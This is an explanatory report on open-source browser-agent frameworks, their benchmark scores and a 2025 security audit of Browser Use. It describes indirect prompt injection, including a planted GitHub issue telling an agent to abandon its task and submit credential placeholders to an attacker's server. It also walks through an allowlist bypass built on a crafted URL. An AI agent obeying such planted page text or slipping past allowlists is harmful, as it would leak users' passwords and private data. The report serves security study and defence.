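# Open-source browser-automation agent frameworks and the security risks of putting them into production

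## How an AI browser agent works and why web pages can mislead it

A browser agent is a large language model connected to a web browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model reads pages and chooses actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a form, until it completes the task or stops without finishing. People use browser agents to book travel, shop and collect data from websites. The framework, which some papers call the harness, is the software that turns pages into input for the model and the model's output into clicks and keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Stagehand are open-source frameworks, so anyone may read, change and run their code.

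A developer can start an AI browser agent with a few lines of Python, but trusting it with a company's or a consumer's logins is harder, partly because of how the agent reads a page.

### One task, step by step

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task as an example. A software maintainer asks an agent to open an issue page on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss faults in it, and post the comment "We are working on it."

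The framework loads the page, captures it in a form the model can process, and builds a prompt. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) says a typical prompt contains the agent's role, the current state of the page, some context from earlier steps and the functions the model may call (go to an address, extract content, enter text, submit). The model answers in a structured format such as JSON, which a program can parse.

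To write the comment, the model might return something like `type(ref: 39, text: "We are working on it.")`. The framework assigned the label 39 to the comment box when it captured the page. It now finds the element with that label, types the text and captures the page again. The new capture shows the text in the box, and the model returns a click on the button that posts it. The next capture shows the posted comment, and the model returns an action that ends the run.

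Much of the engineering goes into keeping the capture up to date with the page. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a commercial agent from Vardanyan's own company and gives an example in which the label 10 refers to a "Cancel" button in one capture and a "Delete" button in the next. The agent's framework adds a version number to every label and refuses any action that refers to an old capture. Microsoft's Playwright MCP gives a model access to a browser through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models tools. Its labels are valid only until the page changes, and using a stale one produces an error, according to Playwright's *Snapshots* page.

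Frameworks also save time by accepting several actions in one answer. When Vardanyan's agent filled in a 28-field form in batches, it needed 10 tool calls instead of 38 and took 104.5 seconds instead of 245.1. The older 0.x versions of Browser Use allowed four actions per step by default, according to its *All Parameters* page. They carried out these actions until the page changed. Batching means fewer captures between actions, which gives the model or a checking program fewer chances to detect a mistake.

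In 2026 some developers replaced the fixed list of actions with code written by the model. Browser Use did so in version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026. According to its *agent settings* page, each step is still one request to the model, but the model writes a short piece of Python, and the framework runs it and returns the output. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, also has the model write its own browser code, working from a terminal. The agent still works in a loop, but a misled model can trigger more kinds of action, because a program can do things that a fixed list doesn't include.

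### Three ways to capture a page

A browser holds each page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The most direct way to capture a page is to turn this tree into text, but on real pages the text becomes very long. Vardanyan shows a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. An accessibility snapshot is a much shorter, simplified list of the page's controls and labels, drawn from a structure that browsers maintain for screen readers. The same field takes up two entries in it, a heading and a text box. The third method is to take a screenshot. A model with vision reads it and answers with coordinates, or with the number of a box that the framework has drawn over the picture.

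| Capture | What the model may miss | What it may receive that a person does not see |
|---|---|---|
| DOM text | Words inside images; anything a script draws on a canvas, as in Google Sheets; which layer lies on top | Hidden and off-screen elements; comments in the page's code |
| Accessibility snapshot | Controls without labels; hidden form inputs; canvas content; which layer lies on top | Off-screen controls; descriptions meant for screen readers |
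| Screenshot | Everything outside the visible area; hidden inputs; where a link leads | Very little, since the pixels are the same |

Some of these gaps only make the agent clumsy. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on recognising web agents by their behaviour, notes that an agent working from text may consider a button that a screenshot agent must first scroll to find. Others matter for safety. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that a hidden input is absent from the accessibility tree, yet the browser submits it with the form. An agent can therefore send a value that its model never received. If a dialog covers the page and the snapshot does not record the overlap, the agent may click a button underneath. Browser Use 0.x had a filter, described in its documentation as slightly experimental, that removed covered elements.

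An attacker has most to gain from the right-hand column. Vardanyan reports that researchers at the browser maker Brave hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, where the user could not see them. A screenshot would capture neither, but it would capture words inside an image or an advertisement, which DOM text omits. Agents that combine methods complete more tasks, but *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) observes that they can also be attacked in more ways.

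No capture method preserves the record of who wrote each part of a page. Iqbal cites measurements showing third-party content on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular sites. Once a framework has flattened such a page, an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both plain text. The browser itself keeps only a partial record of authorship. On the 1,270 real pages Iqbal examined, the browser's standard attribution credited the site with 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or modified.

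### A fixed script for comparison

Older automation tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer run a script that a programmer wrote in advance, with steps such as opening an address, finding a box by its identifier, typing a set sentence and clicking a button. The script types the same sentence whatever the comments on the issue page contain. A site can break the script by moving the box, and a hostile site can replace the expected form with a different one, but the text on the page can't add steps to the script.

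Scripts are predictable but brittle, and the frameworks have tried to recover some of that predictability without the brittleness. In its 0.x versions, Browser Use could save a successful run and replay the clicks and typing with new values, without calling a model for each step. If the page had changed, the replay stopped with an error at the first step it could not match, and the user had to check whether the earlier steps had already sent the form.

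Version 4 of Stagehand goes further and has no object that takes a whole task. Stagehand's *Migrate Browser Use to v4* recommends that a coding assistant write a script once and that developers then reuse it, with model calls only where a page needs judgement. The guide is a pitch from a competitor of Browser Use, and it argues mainly from cost and reliability. Limiting model calls also matters for security, because page text can mislead the model only in steps that send it the page.

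### Instructions and data in one stream

At each step of a browser agent's loop, the model receives the framework's rules, the user's task and the page's content as one stream of input. A framework can put the page between markers and add a rule that everything between them is data. But the markers and the rule are also text, which the model processes along with the rest, and nothing enforces the boundary the way a browser enforces the difference between a paragraph and a script.

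Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions for the model in content that the agent will read. The injection is called indirect because the text reaches the model through a page rather than from the user. On the issue page, the attacker needs only an account that can comment. The agent loads the attacker's comment along with the fault report, and if the model treats the comment as part of its task, the agent follows a link that the maintainer never mentioned.

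Such text need not look like an attack. Shapira and colleagues describe "task-aligned injection", in which the planted text is presented as help with the user's own task, such as a notice that this version of the page is out of date or a hint that one more step gives a better result. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, used a two-sentence note in the style of an office workflow that did not tell the model to disregard its task. A filter for crude commands will miss both. A framework also cannot tell the model to ignore every instruction on a page, because legitimate pages contain many instructions the agent must follow, such as which fields are required and which button to click next.

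Websites have dealt with a related problem, cross-site scripting, for decades. An attacker posts a comment containing code, and the browsers of later visitors run it with the site's authority. Sites counter this by stripping code from whatever users submit. Iqbal points out that an injected sentence contains no code, so this filtering leaves it intact, and it takes effect only when a model reads it. Training can make models less likely to follow injected instructions, but Iqbal quotes OpenAI's concession that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

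### Origins, sessions and the agent as a channel

How much harm a misled agent can do depends on what it can reach. Browsers keep websites apart by origin, the combination of protocol, host and port in a page's address. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" or switching to port 8080 gives the same page a different origin, as Wang and colleagues illustrate. Under the same-origin policy, a script may read another page's data only if all three parts match. Without that rule, a page in one tab could read webmail open in another.

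A session is a logged-in state, usually stored in cookies that the browser sends with each request to a site. Anyone who holds the session can act as the user. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) describes an agent whose run pauses while a person logs in and completes any second check. The run then resumes with the same tabs and cookies, so the agent needs no password from then on.

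The same-origin policy restricts scripts on web pages, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading one site, keeping the text in its history, and typing it into another. Vardanyan's agent saves short notes, such as an order number, so that it can use them after changing tabs. Suppose the maintainer's agent has looked up a customer's details in a support system before it opens the issue page, where an attacker has planted a comment asking for those details as background. If the agent types them into the comment box, both servers receive valid requests from a logged-in user.

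This can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds a frame from another origin. When the user asks for a summary of the page in a text box, the summary includes the frame's contents.

Security researchers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, a term Hossen traces to Hardy's example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers choose the name of its output file. When a caller named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. A browser agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but a page can supply the button to press or the address to enter, and by default nothing checks whether that authority should be used on that target.

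Extending the same-origin policy to the agent works poorly because it would flag harmless transfers and miss some leaks. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on information-flow control (tracking where data came from and blocking it from going where it should not), gives an example of each. One task is to copy a product name from one origin to another, so a warning would only get in the way. In an attack within a single social network, a message planted in the user's inbox gets the agent to paste a recovery address, which only the user should see, into the user's public bio. The policy would miss this leak because the inbox and the bio share an origin. A workable rule has to consider which data is private and what the user asked for, neither of which can be determined from the origin.

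### From a developer's trial to production

"Production" often refers to hosting. The November 2026 release notes for *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) list three ways to go into production: connecting the agent to browsers hosted in a provider's cloud, having the provider run the agent as well, or hosting everything oneself. For security, the important change is in the conditions of use. A developer typically tries out an agent in an empty browser, on a page they picked, and watches it run. In production, the same program has access to real accounts, loads pages that strangers can write to, and runs many times with nobody watching.

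An agent's access to the user's accounts depends on where its browser runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents installed as extensions, which inherit the user's open sessions and stored credentials, from agents that start a clean browser on the user's machine, which begin logged out but can still reach local files. Remote, isolated browsers have access to neither the user's logins nor local files, unless the provider preserves logins between runs. In Browser Use, a single argument can determine whether the agent gets the user's logins. `Browser('chromium')` opens a fresh browser with a temporary profile, while `Browser('chrome')` takes over the Chrome the user has open, including its logins. A task tested in the first will also run in the second, where the agent can do much more harm because it is logged in to the user's accounts.

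Browser Use also accepts an allowlist, a list of the only sites the agent may visit. Zunic calls it "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox", because an allowed page can still send requests to other hosts.

Vardanyan considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems. A small risk in each run becomes a large one over many runs. If a hostile page has probability p of succeeding in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a p of 1% and 100 exposures, that chance is about 63%. Real runs are not independent, and an attacker who can revise the text between attempts may do better. A demonstration on friendly pages can't be used to estimate p, because it measures only how often the agent completes its task.

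Some browser protections also fail when no person is present. Iqbal notes that browsers ask permission before a site uses the camera, show the site's origin in the address bar and block pop-ups until the user clicks, all on the assumption that someone sees the page and performs the action. The *Browser Use* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists no decisions that require the user's approval, although the user can pause or stop a run.

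Ordinary errors also do more harm when an agent runs unattended. Stagehand's guide warns that an action that reports failure may already have clicked, submitted or paid, so an automatic retry may repeat it. An unattended agent therefore needs code that checks the account before retrying, because no developer is watching to do it.

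## 2023 to early 2025: research prototypes become popular frameworks

The first browser agents worked on websites where a wrong click or a repeated purchase did no harm. *WebArena* (2023) is a set of such websites that researchers run on their own machines, built with open-source software that many real sites use and filled with data from those sites. The websites stay the same between runs and show no CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, so research groups can compare their results. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a code repository. People complete about 78% of the 812 tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The best agent in January 2026 completed 71.6%, as *OpAgent* (2026) reports.

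Mind2Web, also from 2023, recorded people carrying out 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. It tested agents on saved copies of the pages, comparing each step with the recorded path, so an agent that took a different but valid route scored lower. The tasks also aged quickly. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 of them and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference paths.

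*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) moved to the live web. Its agent drew numbered boxes around the clickable elements in a screenshot, and GPT-4 with vision chose a number and an action. The agent had at most 15 steps per task, and its prompt kept all earlier thoughts and actions but only the last three pages. It completed 59.1% of 643 tasks across 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. A version that received accessibility text instead of screenshots completed 40.1%.

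WebVoyager became the most widely used live test of browser agents. It left out every site that required a login, and the agent never needed an account for any of its tasks.

### Four frameworks

**Skyvern** came first. Its makers published the code on 28 February 2024, according to the catalogue entry *Skyvern*, and in March it spent a few hours at the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. The developer states a goal, and the model decides the steps using screenshots and a list of interactive elements that the framework extracts from the HTML.

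Skyvern 1.0 ran a single prompt in a loop. When asked to put a phone, a case and a screen protector in an Amazon basket, it sometimes put in three phones. According to Skyvern, version 2.0 added a planner that breaks the goal into smaller ones and tracks what remains, which raised the WebVoyager score from about 45% to 68.7%. It also added a validator that checks whether each item reached the basket, which raised the score to 85.85%. The validator catches the agent's own mistakes, but it is not an independent check against a hostile page because it also relies on what the page shows.

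**Browser Use** began as an experiment by Magnus Müller and Gregor Zunic, who built a prototype in four days and released the first package on 6 November 2024. It converts the page's DOM to text, and the model picks every action. Developers need to supply only the task, but can also choose the model and the browser. In *We Raised $17M to Build the Future of Web for Agents*, Zunic calls vision-based automation slow, expensive and unreliable. In WebVoyager's tests, however, an agent that used screenshots did better overall than a text-only one, though the results date from early 2024 and the two did about equally well on text-heavy sites such as GitHub.

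**Stagehand** instead leaves the order of calls to the developer's program. Browserbase, which rents out hosted browsers, released it on 29 October 2024. It is built on Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling browsers. Browserbase's *Announcing Stagehand* (2024) lists three functions: `act` performs one action described in words, `extract` returns data from a page, and `observe` finds the actions available there. The model handles one call at a time, using a text version of the page.

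Cloudflare's *Browser Rendering Playwright GA, Stagehand support (Beta), and higher limits* (2025) gives an example that uses Stagehand to look up a film. The model finds the search box and clicks the result. A Playwright command then waits for an element matching `.info-wrapper .cast`, which is specific to one site, as in an older script. Finally, the model extracts the title, year, rating, genres and duration. Stagehand 2.0 added an agent that accepts a whole task, but version 4 no longer has that agent.

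**Playwright MCP**, which Microsoft published in March 2025, has no model or agent loop of its own. It offers browser tools to any program that supports MCP, such as Claude Desktop, and that program's model makes all the decisions. At the release, Willison's *microsoft/playwright-mcp* listed tools for navigating, clicking, typing, taking screenshots and saving a page as a PDF. By default the model receives accessibility snapshots, with screenshots as an option. Playwright now advertises more than 70 tools. Playwright MCP also keeps cookies and logins between sessions by default, so a later run may start already logged in to the user's accounts.

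Browser Use and Stagehand have MIT licences, and Playwright MCP has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let companies build the code into closed-source products. Skyvern's AGPL-3.0 licence is stricter because anyone who offers a modified version over a network must give its users the source code.

Browser Use and Playwright both promote their text captures as "deterministic". The click is deterministic, but the model's choice of what to click can still vary between runs.

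### What made them attractive

Yilmaz writes in *Starlet #19 Skyvern* that Skyvern's team talked to hundreds of companies with repetitive manual workflows. Hiring more people did not scale, and scripts for tools such as Selenium needed constant upkeep. A company that collects invoices from fifty suppliers, for example, would have to write and maintain a script for each supplier's site. A single instruction to a browser agent can cover all fifty sites, because the model looks for something that resembles an invoice link.

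An API, which lets programs exchange data directly, would be faster and more reliable than browser automation, but many systems lack one. Sacra's *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation* describes a receptionist's booking system so old that its developer may no longer be alive. The Browser Use blog gives another example, mortgage checks at its customer Vesta, whose agents search US sanctions lists, fetch county tax bills and save each page to the loan file.

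Developers could also choose their model. Skyvern added support for any language model in version 0.1.1, less than three weeks after publishing its code, and Browser Use can run a model on the user's own machine. Users therefore do not depend on one supplier and can switch when a better model appears. But a framework's makers do not know which model will read the pages, so they cannot promise how well it will resist misleading text.

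Getting started takes little code. A complete Browser Use program needs only an import line and `Agent('Find the number of stars of the browser-use repo').run_sync()`. Playwright MCP needs no program, only a short entry in a settings file.

Much of the work that companies wanted done requires a login, unlike counting stars. Skyvern says its customers built agents that log in and fetch invoices, apply for jobs and buy goods from hundreds of websites. These agents hold credentials and can spend money.

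### Stars, downloads and money

Browser Use spread quickly. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 3,254 GitHub stars on 22 December 2024. Three months later, Zunic reported 50,000 stars, more than 15,000 developers and a $17 million seed round led by Felicis Ventures. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the round on 23 March. The star count reached about 60,000 in spring 2025 and 77,321 on 28 January 2026. By 1 December 2026 it was 122,400, according to webscraping.app. The same site listed 26,200 stars for Stagehand and 23,600 for Skyvern that day.

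A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add in one click, so it does not show whether that person ever ran the software, let alone gave it a password. Downloads are a closer measure of use. Browser Use had about 3.1 million over 30 days in early 2026, according to a ranking of Python packages. But automated test systems often download a package again on each run, so the number of users must be far smaller.

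Neither figure shows which version people run. This matters because the software changes quickly; Browser Use had sixteen releases in its first five weeks. Zunic still advises users to pin the exact version they install, partly to protect them from bad releases.

### How Browser Use scored 89.1%

In March 2025, Browser Use ranked first in a list of WebVoyager scores kept by Steel.dev, a company that offers browsers for agents. The free library scored 89.1%, compared with 87% for Operator, OpenAI's commercial browser agent.

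Zunic writes in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the team got the figure by running the agent with GPT-4o, removing 55 tasks and moving old dates forward by a year. The score covers 586 tasks, but removing 55 from the original 643 leaves 588, and Zunic does not account for the other two. The agent's success rate ranged from 80% on Booking.com to 100% on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

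The grading is the weakest part. WebVoyager's automatic grader is a model that receives the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. He et al. found that it agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time. Zunic's team considered this grader poor and added a third verdict, "unknown", for doubtful cases. They manually reviewed every run marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the mistakes.

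The team described no such review of runs marked "success". Correcting "failed" verdicts could only raise the score, while any failures the grader wrongly passed still counted as successes. Xue and colleagues later found that this grader commonly passed failed runs, because agents often ended with a confident answer containing made-up details. On their own set of Browser Use runs, the grader, using GPT-4o, agreed with people only 71.3% of the time.

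Zunic published these caveats and added that WebVoyager mostly tests planning and leaves out technically awkward pages, such as those with embedded frames.

### What Online-Mind2Web found

Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy as well. They built a very simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

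Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the Google agent solved only 22% of a sample from it. Tasks that take a person up to five steps are rated easy, six to ten medium, and eleven or more hard. Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

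| Agent | WebVoyager score, as listed in March 2025 | Online-Mind2Web score, human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | not listed | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | not listed | 30.7% |

Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, a research agent from early 2024, and completed 8.1% of hard tasks. Some failures were small omissions, such as filling in a form without pressing "Submit". The agents other than Operator often ignored part of the task or invented requirements, and when unsure they tended to repeat an action or stop early.

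Lenient grading explains only part of the fall from 89.1% to 30.0%. Browser Use ran on GPT-4o both times, but the second test had harder tasks, banned web search and used human graders. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same Browser Use runs with their own, improved method, it still passed 40.1%, about ten points more than the human graders did. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the harder tasks and the ban on search.

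*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a later audit that stayed closer to the original test, examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many already past. About 15% required facts that a model may have memorised, such as the 100-metre world record. Others were ambiguous, including one that told the agent to "book" a hotel in Paris when it was only meant to find one. An agent that took the instruction literally would have tried to make a reservation.

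When the tasks were repaired and humans graded the results, Operator completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Most of the team work for Emergence AI, which makes the rival Agent-E, but their result agrees with Xue and colleagues' result. For a company choosing a framework, the spread between sites matters more than the average, because a company usually depends on a few particular sites.

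### Where scores stand in late 2026

Agents have since become much better at these tasks. The top score on Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard was 98.5% in March 2026. Browser Use's hosted agent reached 97% on Online-Mind2Web that spring, with no tasks removed.

In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller describes how the company achieved this. In each session, the coding agent Claude Code went through 20 cycles of changing the framework, running the tests and studying the failures. The largest gain came from letting the model write Python to parse pages, an approach that version 1.0 later adopted. Müller spent much of the time rejecting changes that solved only one task, and checked the results on tasks that had not been used in the loop.

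Comparing agents is still difficult because each developer may use a different grader. Browser Use built its own, arguing that a grader limited to screenshots treats data gathered by code as invented. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* shows how much the choice of grader can affect scores. The agent Navigator scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with the automatic grader of Xue and colleagues, while Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% with human graders and 59.3% with the automatic one.

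The underlying model accounts for much of the progress. Browser Use ran its open-source library with different models on a harder set of 100 tasks, and scores ranged from 35.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 80.0% with Claude Fable 5, the latter in June 2026. On a separate set of 180 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score in Browser Use's *Benchmarks* on 29 October 2026, at 81.3.

Neither WebVoyager nor Online-Mind2Web was designed to measure resistance to attack. Their tasks include no planted instructions, and the graders check only whether the agent did what the user asked. An agent that found the right hotel but also sent the user's address to a stranger could still pass. WebVoyager's grader would probably miss the leak, since it receives only the last few screenshots.

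## May 2025: the source-code audit of Browser Use

On 19 May 2025 the security firm ARIMLABS published an audit of Browser Use's source code. The firm had looked for ways a hostile page could take over the agent, a risk the benchmarks did not measure. Mudryi and colleagues reported two vulnerabilities. One let an agent visit sites outside its allowlist, and the other let a web page obtain passwords the user had given the agent.

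### Choice of framework and scope

The auditors wanted a leading agent whose code they could read. They chose Browser Use for its popularity and its WebVoyager score. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use were closed source, and Skyvern 2.0 was open source but scored slightly lower.

The audit can suggest what to test in a closed agent, but it can't show that the agent has the same flaw. The auditors expected their findings to matter for closed agents because those agents follow similar designs, but they also described differences that give some reason for doubt. They reported that Operator and Computer Use process the page with separate, smaller models, while Browser Use did everything in one model call. Operator also had a second model that could pause a suspicious run.

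The audit covered version 0.1.44, in particular the file that holds the browser settings and two files that build the prompt. It did not cover web-ui, a separate graphical interface for Browser Use with flaws of its own. Zunic's release list skips from 0.1.43 (2 May) to 0.1.45 (3 May), but the allowlist flaw was also present in 0.1.43 and earlier versions.

Before turning to the code, Mudryi and colleagues drew up a threat model, a list of what could go wrong in each part of a system. They used MAESTRO, a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance that divides an agent into seven layers:

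- the model
- the data it takes in
- the agent framework
- the infrastructure underneath
- monitoring
- security controls
- the other agents it works with

Older threat models focused on attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data. With a browser agent, a single planted sentence can do damage at several layers, from the page data to the logged-in browser.

The severity ratings in this threat model are the auditors' estimates of likelihood and damage. One risk they rate critical is that an agent fills in a bank card number and the monitoring system saves a screenshot, which every engineer with dashboard access can view.

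The auditors concluded that the open-source version was "not intended for production use 'as-is'" because it lacked critical defences and the monitoring a company would need to notice an agent misbehaving. The prompt contained no guidance on hostile page text, and the framework offered no way to connect an outside checking program. A company could add monitoring itself, but it would then have to keep passwords and card numbers out of the logs.

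### How an address got past the allowlist

The allowlist flaw, CVE-2025-47241, comes from a little-used feature of web addresses. An address can include a username and password before the host, separated from it by an @ sign, as in `https://user:password@example.com`. A port number may follow the host after another colon.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the faulty check. Suppose the developer has allowed only `example.com`, and the agent is about to open `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.

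1. The check used a standard Python function to take out the part after the slashes, `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.
2. To remove a port number, it cut this text at the first colon and kept what came before, `example.com`.
3. That matched the allowlist, so the framework approved the address.
4. The browser treated everything before the @ sign as login details and went to port 8080 on `localhost`, the machine it was running on.

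The same Python function also provides the hostname as a separate field, without login details or port. For this address the field contains `localhost`, which is not on the allowlist, so a check that used it would have refused the address. Using this field works because the check then tests the same host that the browser would connect to.

The old code could also block addresses on a permitted site. It would have reduced `https://user:password@example.com` to `user` and refused the address even if `example.com` was allowed.

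The maintainer pirate changed the check to use only the actual hostname (*fix security issue with url parsing*, 2025). The change went into the main code on 3 May 2025, and version 0.1.45 came out the same day. The change included tests for four decoy addresses that name `example.com` in the login details but lead to `malicious.com`. One has a password after a colon, as in the `localhost` example. Another has only a user name, and the other two add an encoded space or an encoded colon to the user name.

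Only the address with a literal colon would have bypassed the old check. For the others, the check would have compared everything after the slashes with the allowlist and found no match. The additional tests are still useful because a later rewrite of the check could easily mishandle one of those addresses.

An attacker could use the flaw to direct the agent to any host, such as a server for collecting stolen data or an internal service that outsiders can't reach but the agent's machine can. Reaching an internal service this way is called server-side request forgery.

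For the attack to work, the attacker had to get the agent to open the crafted address, for instance through a link or planted text on an allowed page, and the developer had to have set an allowlist. Without an allowlist, which was the default, the check already approved every address, so the bug made no difference.

The settings reproduced in the advisory also show that an option called `disable_security` was on by default, which the audit does not discuss. According to Browser Use's later documentation, which marks the option as not recommended, it "disables all browser security features". Taken literally, that includes the same-origin policy, so a hostile page might have been able to read data from other sites without misleading the model.

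### Severity: 9.3 or 4.0

OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) records that the project's advisory rates the allowlist flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The CVE record rates it 4.0 (medium), as does *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Both scores are for an attack that works over a network, requires no account or action from the user, and has effects beyond the faulty component, but they differ on four other points.

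| CVSS factor | Project's advisory (9.3) | CVE record (4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Exposure of confidential data | High | None |
| Unauthorised changes | None | Low |
| Disruption of service | Low | None |

Under the CVSS formula, raising only the difficulty in the advisory's rating to "high" would lower its score from 9.3 to 7.5, so most of the disagreement is about damage.

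The "High" rating for attack difficulty seems right, because the attack needs both a configured allowlist and a model that opens the crafted address. The "None" rating for impact on confidential data is harder to defend. Once an agent has loaded an internal page, the text is in the model's input, and planted instructions could get the agent to send it elsewhere, though this also requires a successful prompt injection. The 9.3 score makes sense if the flaw is rated as part of such an attack, and the 4.0 if it is rated alone.

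Other assessments are closer to the lower score. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) includes a triage by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded that a proof of concept existed, attackers could not automate the attack, and its technical impact was partial. The same entry shows an EPSS score of 0.0019, an estimated chance of about 0.2% that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

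The choice of score affects which flaws companies fix first, because they use automated scanners to set priorities. A scanner based on OSV's data would report this flaw as critical, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) lists it as medium.

The auditors rated their second finding, credential theft through prompt injection, at 8.8, but it has no CVE number. A scanner that checks installed versions against CVEs would miss it, and upgrading to 0.1.45 did not fix it.

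### Placeholders instead of passwords

Browser Use already had a scheme for keeping passwords away from the model. An early-2025 version of Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* explains the scheme using the example of an agent that logs in to the social network X. The developer stores the user name under `x_name` and the password under `x_password`.

1. The framework keeps the real values and gives the model only the two names, which serve as placeholders.
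2. When the model reaches the login form, it returns an action that types `x_password` into the password box.
3. Just before carrying out the action, the framework replaces the placeholder with the real password.
4. If the password later appears in the text of a page, the framework changes it back to the placeholder before the model receives the page.

This keeps the password out of the text sent to the company that runs the model. As the documentation warned, it does not cover screenshots, so a model with vision could still receive a password visible on the page.

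The larger weakness is in the third step, where the framework replaced the placeholder with the real secret on whatever site the agent was using. A misled model could therefore leak a password it had never received by typing the placeholder into an attacker's form. The auditors thought the allowlist was probably meant to limit this risk, but they found no code connecting it to the replacement step. They also warned that because a model's output varies from run to run, the framework might insert the wrong secret even without an attack.

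### The planted GitHub issue

To demonstrate the theft, Mudryi and colleagues set up a GitHub repository with an issue that contained planted instructions. In their script, they instructed a Browser Use agent running on GPT-4o to open the repository and read its issues, including the descriptions. They gave the agent two secrets, `x_username` and `x_password`, and set no allowlist.

The planted text imitated the format of the framework's own messages. It contained instructions for the model to drop its earlier task, visit a demonstration server belonging to ARIMLABS, join all the placeholders in its prompt into one string and submit it there. The user had asked the agent only to read the issues, which requires no password.

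The secrets were two dummy strings, `arimlabs_user` and `arimlabs_password`. Nothing else could leak, because the script supplied no real account or logged-in session. The model was given only the placeholder names, so the dummy values could reach the server only if the framework substituted them while typing into the attacker's form. The model therefore had to keep the tags that mark a placeholder. Without the tags, the server would have received just the two names.

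Mudryi and colleagues say their exploit works, and the mechanism is plausible given how the framework handled placeholders. But their paper does not include a transcript of a run, a record of what the server received or the number of attempts. The demonstration shows a way passwords could leak, but it gives no success rate that a company could use to estimate how often that would happen.

The demonstration did not use the allowlist bug. If the developer had allowed only GitHub, the framework should have refused to open the ARIMLABS server, but before version 0.1.45 an attacker could have bypassed this restriction by putting `github.com` and a colon in the login part of the server's address. The auditors note that the two flaws could be combined in this way but do not demonstrate it.

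### Where the page text sat in the prompt

The auditors partly blamed the order of the prompt. They wrote that Browser Use added the page's content at the end, and that language models give the most weight to the beginning and end of a long input. An attacker's text on the page would therefore get extra weight.

The paper is inconsistent about this order. A numbered list puts the system prompt first, the page second and the user's task last, but the printed prompt template puts the page last, after the task. The list is probably wrong, because the template is more detailed and the paper's prose agrees with it in two places.

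Even with the page at the end, the effect on security is uncertain. For their claim about attention, Mudryi and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which measured how well models find and use information at different positions in a long text, but not whether they obey instructions planted there. Mudryi and colleagues don't report repeating the attack with the page in the middle.

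The paper lists several defences, including adding a reminder of the rules after any outside content, which would put trusted text last. It also recommends separating a planner, which receives only trusted input, from an executor that handles web pages. The paper doesn't test either defence on Browser Use, and its figures for how well such defences work come from other studies.

### How the findings changed in the retelling

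The auditors' later accounts were more dramatic than their paper. In May 2025 a Hacker News user, mykytamudryi, in *More than 1,500 AI projects are now vulnerable to a silent exploit*, attributed "zero-click agent hijacking" to the CVE itself, writing that an attacker could take control of an agent by getting it to visit a malicious page. That describes the prompt injection finding, whereas the CVE covers only the check on addresses, as a commenter pointed out with the example `https://example.com:pass@google.com`, which leads to Google. The figure of 1,500 refers to projects that depend on Browser Use, including any that had set no allowlist and so were not relying on the faulty check.

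*The security debt of browsing AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by two ARIMLABS consultants, instead attributes the bypass to "unicode homographs", addresses that look like a trusted one but contain a similar letter from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The advisory does not mention homographs, and the published code does not support this explanation. The old check compared characters exactly, so a domain with a Cyrillic letter would not have matched `example.com`. The code does support the advisory's explanation, the cut at the first colon.

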